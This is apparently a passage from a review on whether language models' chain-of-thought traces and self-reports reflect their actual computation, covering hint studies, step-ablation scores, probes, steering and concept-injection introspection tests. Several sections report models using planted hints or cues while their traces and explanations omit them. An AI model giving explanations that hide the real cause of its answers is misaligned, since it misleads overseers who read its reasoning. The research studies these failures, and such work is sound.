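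Later work uses probabilities, which can reveal an effect too small to change the answer. *LIFT* (2025) measures how far the logarithm of the answer's probability falls when a step and everything after it are removed. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the measure is ln 2, or about 0.69. This measure can't isolate a single step because it includes the effect of all the later ones. But cutting a trace short avoids inserting mistakes, which may make the text so unnatural that the model behaves unpredictably.

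### Planted hints

Researchers can also plant something in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it in its trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the right one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their traces, the models never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever answer they gave.

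Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models often use a hint without mentioning it. When the prompt included an answer, the models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another 2025 study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable reasoning training. Reasoning training may therefore make models more likely to acknowledge hints, but the difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 figures suggests that the rate depends heavily on the test.

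A trace that omits a hint is incomplete, but its steps may still have helped to produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested this on cases where a small model switched to a hinted answer. At least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint. Yet in many settings, replacing traces that left it out with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases.

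They then separated two routes by which a hint could affect the answer. To test the direct route, they added the hint to the question but kept the trace the model had written without it. To test the indirect route, they left the hint out of the question and inserted the trace the model had written with the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the inserted trace raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The traces had therefore carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning it. But this doesn't show that the reasoning in the traces mattered, because a trace often states its answer near the end and the model could have copied it.

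Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question. With 16 attempts, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once. They take this as evidence that single traces leave things out for lack of space. But a model that mentioned the opinion in only 13% of its traces would also reach 89% in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from inserted traces.

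### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step separately. They first record the answer the model gives after its full trace. They then stop the model right after the step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability of that same answer. They compare this probability for the step as written and for an altered version with a random amount, from −3 to 3, added to the numbers.

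A step may seem unimportant because earlier steps already support the answer. The researchers therefore make the comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. This gives two effects, where P is the probability of the original answer:

necessity = P(step intact) − P(step altered), with earlier steps intact

sufficiency = P(step intact) − P(step altered), with earlier steps altered

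True-Thinking Score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

Here is an invented example.

| Earlier steps | P, step intact | P, step altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.30)/2, or 0.16. The step seems almost useless when the earlier steps are intact, but it matters a lot when they are unreliable. The formula ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, so a mistaken step that pushes the model away from its final answer also counts as one the model used.

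Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its measured effect scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but the largest did not have the fewest. High scores were rare, and for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, only 6.4% of steps on competition problems scored above 0.3.

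Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, and some were checks. In one problem, the model finds that the side of an octagon is about 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", computes the same expression to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005, so the check had almost no measured effect on the answer, although a labeller would reasonably mark it as verification.

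### What a low score can mean

The check of the octagon may have been redundant. A successful check confirms an answer the model already has, so we would expect it to have little effect. The sufficiency measure is meant to detect steps that matter only when others fail, but it alters only the earlier numbers. A capable model might work out the answer again from the question and the earlier words, which are left unchanged.

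The model may also notice an altered number and ignore it. In one example, the model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the check to include several nonsensical powers and coefficients changes the model's confidence in cot x by less than a hundred-billionth. Someone who had followed the derivation would ignore that check too. A low score could therefore mean either that the model never uses its checks or that it reads a bad check and rejects it.

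Forcing an early answer creates a more serious problem. If a model is adding 40 unfamiliar numbers one at a time, a researcher might stop it after the third addition and demand the total. The answer will almost certainly be wrong whether the running total is correct or off by 2, so the third addition scores close to zero. In normal use, however, the model would carry an error in that step through the other 37 additions to the final total. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, as we would expect if the method undervalues early ones.

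Abstract steps are also harder to test because they often contain no numbers to alter. The researchers delete such steps instead, and they leave the words of the earlier steps unchanged. If the earlier steps contain no numbers either, the two halves of the score measure the same thing. For a set of common-sense questions, the researchers had GPT-5 subtly change the meaning of steps, such as by replacing "bookstores" with "train stations". This method would suit abstraction prompts better. Scores on these questions were also mostly low, with a few high ones.

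A low score therefore shows that a particular small change had little immediate effect, but the model may still have needed the step.

### Removing steps and steering the model

To test the scores, Zhao and colleagues deleted steps from finished traces and asked for the answer again. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. The scores therefore identify steps that a model needs in its context when it answers. They may miss steps that it needed only to produce later steps. In a sum of 40 numbers, for example, the first 30 running totals could be deleted from the finished trace because the later totals include them, but the model had to write them to reach those later totals.

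Training a model to write shorter traces avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488. This is a reduction of a third, although they report it as 66%, which is about the share that remained. Training on traces that the model had written concisely led to a similar length, 496 tokens, but only 79% accuracy. Choosing steps by score therefore seems to have preserved something useful.

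On GSM8K, the trained model's traces were 20% shorter and its accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. The initial 76% is surprisingly low, since a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters scored 91% on GSM8K in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026). The training may also have fixed a problem with the format of the answers.

The researchers also tried to control whether a model uses a step without changing the step's wording. They compared the model's internal activity on steps with very high scores and steps with a score of zero, and took the average difference as a "TrueThinking direction". They added this direction to the activity on an altered step that the model had been ignoring. If the model started using the step, its answer should change from correct to wrong.

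Adding the direction made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model use the altered step in 55.0% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4.0% for a random direction of the same size. Subtracting the direction should make a model ignore an altered step that had misled it. Doing so corrected 55.7% of the wrong answers, but a random direction corrected 26.9%. For a small Nemotron model on harder problems, the figures were 91.2% and 76.5%. Apparently, almost any disturbance can stop a misleading step from affecting the answer, so the evidence that researchers can make a model use a step is more convincing, although that effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, at 17.6% on the first set.

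Adding the direction also helped models use their own checks. When a model had written a correct check but followed an earlier error anyway, the best setting corrected about 51% of the answers. The words were the same in both conditions, so the wording of a check doesn't determine whether it plays a part in the reasoning operation.

### Whether traces are explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace explains an answer only if its steps influence the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, and no critical cause is missing. They do not require the trace to describe every internal computation. They point to hints that traces leave out and to errors that models correct silently. For example, a model may calculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then use the right value, 13, without comment. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer than the model did.

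Barez and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in the architecture of language models, which process information along many routes at once. A trace presents one sequence of steps, and if a researcher removes one, the model may still reach the same answer by another route. They still consider traces useful for communicating and for monitoring models, but they object to treating them as explanations without further tests, a practice they believe is common. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and it labeled 21.7% as relying on traces as accounts of a model's reasoning.

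Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, go further and advise researchers to stop searching traces for meaning that would help users. Some of their evidence comes from models trained to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a standard route-finding algorithm, which a program can check. These models often found a correct route after writing invalid steps, or a wrong route after valid ones, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Other models, trained on mazes paired with traces from different mazes, solved new mazes about as well. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces.

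The experiment with swapped traces shows that a model can benefit from writing a trace whose content is irrelevant. It is weaker evidence about models trained on valid traces, because a model trained on swapped traces learns to produce answers that don't depend on the trace's content. The invalid steps written by models trained on valid traces are more direct evidence about such models, although the models tested learned only one narrow task.

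Kambhampati and colleagues also report that people were more likely to accept an answer they could not check, even a wrong one, when it came with a trace or a summary of the trace. The researchers recommend checking the solution itself instead of relying on the trace.

The main reply is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing anything down. If so, the written steps are part of the computation, and altering the relevant ones should change the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that written steps may affect the answer more in such cases, but want researchers to test this for each task.

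### What models can solve without writing

How much a model needs written reasoning depends on the task. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* compared three models with and without it. On average, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by about 61 percentage points on both GSM8K and MATH, but by only 3.2 points on MMLU and 1.4 on a set of difficult school science questions. This matches Lanham and colleagues' finding that models hardly use their written reasoning on school science.

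To measure how much step-by-step reasoning helps a model, researchers need to compare it with answers in which the model can't reason. Ariel and colleagues tested two ways of getting such answers. They either asked for the answer alone or forced it by writing the opening of the answer for the model and stopping it after 16 tokens. On MATH-500, step-by-step reasoning raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, by 2.7 points over the requested answers and 16.0 points over the forced ones. The model had written long answers to 79% of the questions despite being asked for the answer alone, so the smaller figure understates how much it needed written reasoning.

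Forcing models to answer immediately also shows how much they can do without written steps. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, tested models this way on easy mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical contestant in an American mathematics competition 3.5 minutes, and this time had been doubling about every nine months. If the trend continued, the best models of late 2026 would solve about half of the problems that take nine minutes. The human times are rough, because Opus 4.5 estimated them.

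Some models can also do better when given text unrelated to the problem. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler, such as a list of numbers, before the answer. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 did not improve when given dots as filler. So when a model does better with a trace, some of the improvement may come from extra computation that the words don't describe.

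A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still use the steps when it does write them. But if altering the written steps doesn't change the model's answer to such a problem, we learn little, because the model had another way to reach the answer.

### Altering the levels of a self-prompted ladder

These methods could test whether the upper levels of a self-prompted ladder affect the answer. The closest precedent is *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), which tested traces that break a question into smaller ones. Corrupting these traces changed the answer much more often than corrupting ordinary ones did. A ladder might similarly make a model depend more on what it has written, but that dependence wouldn't show that the abstraction helped.

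In the gas problem, the temperature doubles and the volume grows eightfold. The ladder's first level gives the ideal gas law, and its second describes what such laws have in common. The model then writes its working and answers that the pressure falls to a quarter. A researcher could change the first level to state that pressure is proportional to temperature times volume. A model that followed it would answer that the pressure rises 16-fold. That answer would be much better evidence that the model used the first level than just any change in its answer.

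A similar test is harder to devise for the second level. If a false version of "what such laws have in common" leads to no particular wrong answer, it is unclear which part of the calculation that level could be guiding. Researchers could still delete the level, reword it or replace it with the same level from another problem. They should test each change both with the original working in place and with the model writing new working, because a principle may affect the answer only through the working.

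| Answer changes with original working? | Answer changes with new working? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The level is decorative, or the model ignored or repaired the change |
| No | Yes | The level affects the answer through the working |
| Yes | Yes | The model also uses the level directly when it answers |
| Yes | No | The model repairs the change when it has room to write |

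The True-Thinking Score in its current form would miss the second pattern, because it makes the model answer before writing any working. Researchers would also need several runs per condition, including some where the model writes new working with the ladder unchanged. Otherwise they could mistake ordinary variation for an effect.

The choice of problems matters as much as the edits. A capable model can probably solve the gas problem immediately, so it might give the right answer whatever the ladder contained. A better test would use problems that the model usually gets wrong when it must answer immediately but usually gets right with the full ladder. If removing or swapping the upper levels made no difference on these problems, the upper levels probably changed only the wording.

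## Measurements of what happens inside the model

Deleting a level of a ladder can show that an answer depends on that level, but not how the model used it. If a model's parameters are public, researchers can also record the numbers it computes, change them, and see what happens to the answer.

### Activations, probes, features and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers, called activations. These depend on the earlier text as well as the token itself, so "bank" has different activations after a passage about rivers than after one about money.

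A probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train to predict something from a language model's activations, such as whether a sentence contains a calculation. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the language model may never use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks activations down into features. Researchers train it, without labels, to rebuild each list of activations from a few features in a large collection. They usually name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active, so the name is a hypothesis.

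Steering means changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers often compute a "direction" by subtracting the average activations on text without some property from the average on text with it, then add that direction to the activations. They call this concept injection when they use it to test whether models notice changes to their own processing. If adding the direction changes the model's behaviour as expected, and adding a random direction of the same size doesn't, the direction can cause the behaviour. Probes and clusters of similar activations can only show that information is present.

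### What probes can tell apart

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, trained probes to recognise eight reasoning operations, such as recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts and doing arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled the passages by operation and agreed with the majority of human labellers on 76% of a small sample. They then measured how often a probe scored a random passage with a label higher than a random passage without it, where guessing gives 50%.

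For Qwen3-8B, the probes averaged 94%. A classifier based only on which words a passage contained reached 85%, and one based only on the passage's position in the trace reached 72%. The probes also did well on passages with vocabulary typical of a different operation, so they were not just detecting keywords.

But the word-based classifier ignored word order and the rest of the trace, while activations reflect both. A model that understands the sentence "Now I recall the formula" will represent its meaning whether or not the formula affects the answer. Because GPT-5 based its labels on the text, the probes learned to recognise what a passage appears to be doing.

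### Puzzles that need the same transformation

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) looked at the activations of models that had read a puzzle but not yet started to answer. Each puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to new grids. A program generated 1,600 puzzles for 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count". It built each puzzle from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as recolouring or moving them.

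The researchers measured how often two puzzles that shared a property had more similar representations than two that didn't. By chance, this would again happen 50% of the time. They did this for Qwen3.5-27B and for VARC, a tiny model they trained only on these puzzles.

| Shared property | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
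| Way of selecting objects | 57.7% | 54.8% |

In Qwen's early layers, layout mattered most. At layer 39, comparing only puzzles that looked alike lowered the figure for action from 73.4% to 71.6%, so visual similarity explains little of that figure.

The models thus grouped puzzles more by the required transformation than by the higher-level concept. They may still have understood the concepts. Half of the concepts mainly concern which objects to select, so puzzles that share one often require different actions.

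A model that groups puzzles by action also doesn't necessarily solve them. VARC grouped them more clearly than Qwen but got 17.6% of the test grids right, compared with 63.5% for Qwen. The comparison is rough because VARC's representations were codes it had learned for each puzzle. Qwen solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest shifting a puzzle's representation towards another cluster to see whether the model then applies that cluster's transformation.

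### Formal and everyday versions of a problem

An abstraction prompt often leads a model to restate an everyday problem in formal terms. *Reasoning Compartmentalization*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, compares pairs of problems with identical logic, one in a formal language and one in everyday language. Models did worse on the everyday versions. The two versions activated largely separate internal representations, and training on one helped little with the other.

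The researchers then trained models to translate everyday problems into formal ones. The models' reasoning improved significantly, but their representations of the two kinds of problem remained largely separate. The researchers conclude from experiments that altered the activations that the training improved "routing", meaning that it gave everyday problems better access to the processing the models used for formal ones. An abstraction prompt could work the same way, in which case rewording the problem would itself cause a selection change.

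Separate representations don't prove that the operations are different, since a model could have learned the same procedure twice, once for each format. Some internal causes of a model's reasoning carry over between wordings. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models towards logical reasoning that doesn't depend on what an argument is about. The results in other widely used languages stayed within 5 to 10 percentage points of those in English, but the gains were smaller in languages rarer in training text.

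### Words that take on a new meaning

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tracked how a model's representations changed during long reasoning traces, then tested whether the changes mattered. The study used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on puzzles about rearranging four blocks. A disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the words, so "pick up" might become "attack" and "put down" might become "succumb". The model has to work out from the rules what each action does.

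QwQ solved 96% of 300 ordinary puzzles but only 35% of the same puzzles in one disguise. Accuracy varied greatly across the 15 disguises the researchers used. It was 48% when the replacement words were mystical terms but 5% when they all came from gardening, perhaps because the gardening words' usual meanings suggested the wrong relationships. The researchers left out one disguise made of random letters because QwQ recognised the original puzzle behind it.

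The researchers averaged the activations for each action word at regular points in the traces and subtracted the average for all four actions. As the reasoning went on, the representation of "attack" became more similar to those of the words for "pick up" in the other disguises. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. QwQ's representations had come to depend less on an action's name and more on its role.

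To test whether this helped, the researchers took refined representations from 40 solved puzzles. They mixed these into the activations for the corresponding words early in the traces of about 100 other puzzles per disguise. Some representations came from the same disguise as the new puzzle, and others were averages over all disguises.

| Representation added | Layer | Average change in accuracy |
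|---|---|---|
| Same disguise | 20 | +1.4 to +1.8 points |
| Average of all disguises | 20 | +1.4 to +1.8 points |
| Same disguise | 40 | +0.6 points |
| Average of all disguises | 40 | +1.4 points |
| Random | 20 | −0.4 points |

The largest gain for any one disguise was 11 points, but that was the best result from four layers, so luck probably contributed. The average gains are small, and the evidence for them is weak. The lowest p-value was 0.021 in a one-sided test, which would be above the usual 0.05 threshold after correcting for even three comparisons.

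Other controls gave mixed results. Subtracting the refined representations lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points more than subtracting mismatched ones, which suggests that QwQ uses the refined ones. In a smaller test, however, adding mismatched representations in later layers helped about as much as adding the right ones. QwQ also kept reasonable accuracy when the researchers gave all the actions the same representation, so it must be able to get much of the information elsewhere, such as from the surrounding text.

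QwQ's base model, the model before reasoning training, showed nearly the same shift when it read QwQ's traces, so the ability to adapt the representations came before that training. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, the training added the tendency to write traces long enough to use this ability. They could not confirm that the base model would also benefit, because it broke down on such long texts.

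### A feature that triggers step-by-step reasoning

A much smaller intervention can have a much larger effect. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* looked for features that differed between requests for an immediate answer and requests for step-by-step reasoning, and kept those that improved answers when strengthened. It then told models to answer directly and strengthened one or a few of these features only while the model chose its first token. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

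| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with steering | Reasoning requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

This is strong evidence of a selection change. The steering was the same for every question, so it couldn't have contained information about how to solve any particular one.

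To check whether the feature simply responds to the typical wording of step-by-step answers, the researchers used a control they call pseudo-chain-of-thought, the prompt that asked for "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without any calculation. It activated the feature even less than a request for a direct answer did. Prompts such as "Solve the problem carefully", which don't mention steps, activated it much more.

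The control shows that naming these expressions in a prompt isn't enough to activate the feature. It is weaker evidence about the format itself, because the feature is active mainly at the start of a response, before the model has written most of the formatted text. The prompt also forbade reasoning, which may have affected the feature's activation.

Stronger activation was not associated with higher accuracy across prompts or individual questions. Among 200 GSM8K questions, activation had almost no correlation (−0.02) with whether a reasoned answer was correct. The researchers therefore interpret activation as a sign that the model has started reasoning, not that it is reasoning well.

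They also suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned step by step. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its responses became slightly longer. Suppressing 25 unrelated features would show how much of this drop was specific to reasoning.

The steering may work just by changing the first word of the response. In Llama 3.1 8B, it made "Let" the most likely first token, whereas the most likely ones without steering included "$" and "16". Once a model has written "Let", an explanation is a natural continuation. Researchers could test this by starting the unsteered model's response with "Let".

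### Features that follow words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether supposed reasoning features respond to particular words. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into web text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became more active.

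Gemini 3 Pro then looked for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. It wrote text that activated the features but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning traces so that they no longer activated the features. On this evidence, none of the 248 counted as a genuine reasoning feature. Many of them responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

Sparse autoencoders may be prone to this because they have to describe activations with few features. A word like "wait" appears in many traces in much the same form, while the reasoning around it varies. One feature can therefore represent the word, while representing everything else would take more.

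The standard was strict, since each feature had to survive up to ten rounds of attempts to find counterexamples. Results from the same test on features with an uncontroversial meaning would be a useful comparison. Ma and colleagues also point out that their method would miss reasoning if it were spread over many features.

These results don't refute the reasoning-trigger feature, because the researchers chose it for its effect on answers. But Ma and colleagues warn that strengthening a feature for a word can change a model's behaviour simply by making it write that word, and "Let" may be an example. Such a feature could still cause a change of operation, but it would be a cue for the reasoning rather than a representation of it.

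### Reasoning behaviours before reasoning training

If reasoning training mostly teaches models when to use operations they already have, steering a base model at the right moments should recover much of the benefit. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tests this by combining a base model with a reasoning model. The base model writes the text, and the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two predict different next tokens, the researchers use the reasoning model's activations to identify which of 5 to 15 kinds of step should come next, then steer the base model towards it.

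The results depended on how the reasoning model was trained. For the four models trained by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model. It recovered only 11% for the four trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. The table shows one pair of each type, and both pairs have the same base model.

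| Reasoning model | Test | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (trial and error) | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (trial and error) | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B (imitation) | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| R1-Distill-32B (imitation) | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

For the models trained by trial and error, the researchers steered about 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of these pairs, choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering in random directions made the base model perform worse than no steering.

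This supports the selection hypothesis for training by trial and error, though the reasoning model determined where to steer as well as which step to take, and the researchers had trained the directions to make the base model's next token match the reasoning model's. Still, a handful of directions can't contain the solutions to hundreds of different problems. The low figure for models trained by imitation could mean that they learned new operations, or, as the researchers acknowledge, that this kind of steering is too crude to bring out what the base model can do.

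*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined backtracking, in which a model abandons its approach and tries another. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) had found that reasoning models backtrack more often than ordinary ones. Ward and colleagues ran the same traces through the base model Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They calculated a direction for each model from its activations shortly before backtracking.

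The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own direction did, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model already contained the relevant information but did not use it to backtrack, so the training must have done more than select an operation the base model could already perform. It seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

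The researchers measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so the effect could partly be a change in wording. But the base model's direction did not directly make these words more likely, which suggests that it represents something more general. It was also often present when the model did not backtrack, so it can be only part of the cause.

These experiments concern training, which changes a model's parameters. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged, so when an abstraction prompt leads a model to use a different operation, the prompt has probably changed which of its existing operations the model selects. The imitation results are a reason not to assume that every useful operation was there from the start.

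### What would show a different operation

To show that a prompt changed which operation the model performs, researchers would need to find a distinct internal cause and produce it without the prompt. The answers should then change in the specific way expected from the new operation, not just become more accurate, and the same change should appear when the wording is different.

The sum from 1 to 100 allows a sharper test. If a model sometimes adds term by term and sometimes uses the formula n(n+1)/2, researchers could record its activations in both cases, with plain wording throughout, and calculate the direction that separates the two sets. They could then add this direction to the model's activations while it works in lofty language on a list whose final 100 is misprinted as 101. The answer would indicate which method the model used, since term-by-term addition gives 5,051 and the formula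 with n = 101 gives 5,151.

| Answer with steering | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| 5,151 | The direction makes the model use the formula |
| 5,051, with talk of a formula | The direction changes only the wording |
| 5,051, with the same working as before | The direction has no effect here |
| Any other number | The steering disrupted the calculation |

Adding a random direction should not change the answer to 5,151. Subtracting the original direction from a run that uses the formula should change the answer back to 5,051. Researchers should test subtracting a random direction as well, since doing so also corrected many answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

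The next step would be to check whether the abstraction prompt activates the same direction and leads to the same answers. If it does, and steering alone also produces 5,151, the model already had the formula and the prompt changed which operation it selected. To call the operation new, researchers would have to show that neither steering nor other prompts can produce it.

If the direction worked only with the original wording, it might represent that wording, or the model might have separate versions of the same procedure for different formats, as the experiments with formal and everyday problems suggest. Researchers could then calculate a new direction for each wording and test whether it also changes the answer from 5,051 to 5,151.

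## Whether models can observe their own processing

A researcher could ask a model what method it used instead of searching its activations, but psychologists have learned to be careful with self-reports. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by thinking of a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would.

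### Explanations given after the answer

In a comparable experiment in *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told small language models before each multiple-choice question that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested attributed them to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

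The explanations left out the main cause, as reasoning traces often do with planted hints. The model might still have used the expert's opinion internally while writing the explanation. To test this, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represented which option the expert had named, and altered it during the explanation. In the most promising case, the direction predicted the option almost perfectly, and altering it changed which words the model was likely to write next. But a direction calculated the same way from scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with the expert's choice. One model passed a test of this kind on one measure, but the alterations being compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that a link between the explanation and the original cause is "not established", though one may exist.

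A model can also describe a sensible method that it didn't use. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, and another determined from the 6 and the 9 that its last digit was 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

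The model's training text contains many explanations of schoolbook addition, so the model probably learned to explain addition from people but developed its own way of doing it. The tracing used a separately trained approximation of parts of the model, so the tracing may be wrong in some details. But neither the correct answer nor the explanation gave any sign that the model had added differently from how it said it had.

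### Privileged access and second-order representation

A model can describe itself accurately without observing itself. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself a language model just because it was trained to.

Comșa and Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. Song and colleagues replied that a model could meet this standard too easily, by reading its own earlier text, which anyone else could also read. They require privileged access, meaning that introspection must provide more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider without special knowledge of the situation could get with the same or less computation. Lindsey finds this definition more convincing.

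Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require a second-order representation, meaning one that represents something about another representation, such as that an answer was a guess. Everything a model writes depends on its internal states, so that dependence alone is not enough. For example, a model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review, but nobody would call that introspection. The requirement also excludes a simple alarm, such as a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a program would have information that an outside reader lacked, but it would not be representing its own state in this sense.

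Some philosophers reject this picture of self-knowledge and argue that people learn about their own minds through the same kinds of inference they use to understand other people's. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that models could meet this looser standard more easily, but they don't think most readers understand "introspective awareness" this way.

### The concept-injection experiment

To check a report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state was. Lindsey achieved this by creating the state artificially. The main experiment had four steps:

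1. Record a model's activations when someone asks it to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a direction that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and that this will happen in some trials but not in others.
3. Add the bread direction to the activations at one layer while asking whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
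4. Have another model grade the response. To succeed, a response has to be coherent, report an injection and name the right concept. It also has to report the injection before it mentions the concept.

Lindsey set out four criteria for introspective awareness. The experiment tests the first three fairly directly.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the experiment tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | The researcher chose the concept, so the right answer is known |
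| Grounding | A different internal state would lead to a different description | Some trials have an injection and others don't |
| Internality | The model does not infer its state from its own output | The report has to come before the concept word |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state | Indirectly: the urge to write "bread" does not by itself answer a yes-or-no question about injections |

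Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey tried many settings, so the best result may slightly overstate the success rate. But Opus 4.1 never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so lucky guesses can't explain the successes.

In one failed trial, the model responded to an injection of "ocean" with "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had influenced the model's words, but the model wrongly reported no injection. When injections were too strong, the model rambled about the concept or wrote nonsense.

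Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also have reported injections only because doing so let it talk about the concept. In a variant of the prompt that let it talk about any topic if it detected nothing, it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

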